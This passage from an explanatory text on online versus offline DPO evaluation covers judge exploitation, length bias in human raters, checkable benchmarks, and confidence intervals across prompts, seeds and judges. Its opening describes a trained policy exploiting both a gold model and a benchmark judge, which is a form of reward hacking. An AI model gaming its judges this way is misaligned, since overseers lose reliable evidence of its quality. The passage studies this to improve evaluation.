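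A gold model and a separate benchmark judge therefore failed together. The conditions were severe, with up to 1,200 training steps and no KL penalty, and OpenAI developed both judges that the policy exploited. The study also had no offline arm, so it can't show how much of a typical online lead comes from such exploits. It does show that agreement between two model judges is weak evidence of quality after heavy optimization, and that reading a sample of the answers can reveal problems that the scores don't reflect.

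The win rates in the Google DeepMind experiment show which arm did better according to the gold model, but people might disagree with its ratings even when no policy exploits the model.

Using human raters removes the direct link between judge and reward model. Guo and colleagues' raters strongly preferred online DPO's summaries, so its lead in that study is unlikely to be purely artificial. But people also favour longer answers. In the table above, their preference for GPT-4's detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0% when the baseline was of similar length. Human evaluation is also slow and expensive, so studies tend to use few prompts. If people labelled the offline pairs, the human raters share tastes with those labellers, which may bias the comparison in favour of the offline arm.

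### Evaluation without a judge

A program can check answers in mathematics and code, so a judge's stylistic bias can't explain the online lead on Math500 in the Meta study or the harm from infrequent sampling in the *Humanline* mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues. Such tests have limited coverage, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no checkable answer.

Testing on questions with checkable answers can reveal losses that a model judge's scores miss, even when the policy was trained on open-ended prompts. After Lanchantin and colleagues trained a policy with online DPO on WildChat prompts alone, its AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4o as judge, rose from 32.0 to 62.8, while its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on open-ended and checkable prompts together gave 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500, so the loss was avoidable. The paper doesn't report the same test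 for offline DPO, so we can't tell whether online training damages mathematical skill more than offline training does.

Swamy and colleagues removed the judge in another way. They worried that the online arm might be exploiting GPT-4o, so they recomputed the objective that both kinds of training are supposed to minimize:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{preference data}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

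The first term is small when the policy's probabilities fit the human choices in the dataset well. The second measures drift from the reference model, and the team estimated it on samples from the policy. Training the offline DPO policy for a round with the reward model improved this objective. GPT-4o was not used to calculate the objective, so its preferences can't have produced the improvement.

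The test shows that the extra round optimized the stated objective better, but not that it produced better summaries. If the labellers favoured long summaries, a policy that reproduces that bias will fit the data well. Tang and colleagues' classification results showed that a policy can also rank stored responses correctly while writing poor ones. Because the objective is a sum, it can improve through less drift alone, without a better fit to human preferences.

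### Uncertainty over prompts, seeds and judges

A win rate has several sources of error, and the reported margin of error often covers only one. The judge's inconsistency is the easiest to measure. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as a judge three times with identical instructions and answers, at a temperature of zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average the verdict changed between win, tie and loss for 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. These changes were concentrated among near-ties, and most cancelled out in the average. The same inconsistency matters more when a language model labels training pairs, because each verdict then counts individually.

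The judge's instructions also affect the score. When Yorke's judge was given shorter instructions and had to give a verdict without reasoning, the score fell by 4.1 points. Instructions that put accuracy first changed the score by only 0.5 points, although they changed more individual verdicts than an unchanged rerun did. A study should therefore publish its judge's exact version and prompt, and repeat each setup at least once.

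Uncertainty due to the choice of prompts should be estimated from the difference between the two arms on each prompt. A bootstrap does this by randomly resampling the prompts with replacement many thousands of times and recalculating the lead each time. Each resample should keep all the data for a prompt together, including both arms' answers and all the judge's verdicts. Otherwise the calculation treats repeated verdicts on one prompt as if they came from different prompts.

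Seeds need separate training runs. The standard errors in Meta's mathematics table come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, so they don't show how much the score would change if the team trained the policy again. With $n$ prompts and $K$ training runs per arm, the approximate standard error of the lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n}+\frac{s_{\text{on}}^2+s_{\text{off}}^2}{K}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the difference across prompts, and $s_{\text{on}}$ and $s_{\text{off}}$ are the standard deviations between training runs. Take 500 prompts with $s_d=60$ points, and three runs per arm with a standard deviation of 2 points each. The standard error is then 3.1 points. With 5,000 prompts it falls only to 1.8, because most of what remains is variation between runs.

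This formula is harder to apply to judges. Treating Meta's two Arena-Hard leads, 21.8 and 12.2, as a random sample of judges gives an average of 17.0 with a 95% interval of about 61 points either way. Two judges are far too few for this calculation, and researchers don't choose judges at random. A paper is more informative if it reports the lead under each judge, with a separate interval for variation across prompts and seeds, and states which judges are related to the labeler.

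Confidence intervals also matter when a study reports that a gap has closed. In *Humanline*, ordinary online DPO led the modified offline version by only 0.2 points. If both win rates have a standard error of about 1.4 points and their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −3.7 to 4.1 points. The result is compatible with both no gap and an online lead of four points.
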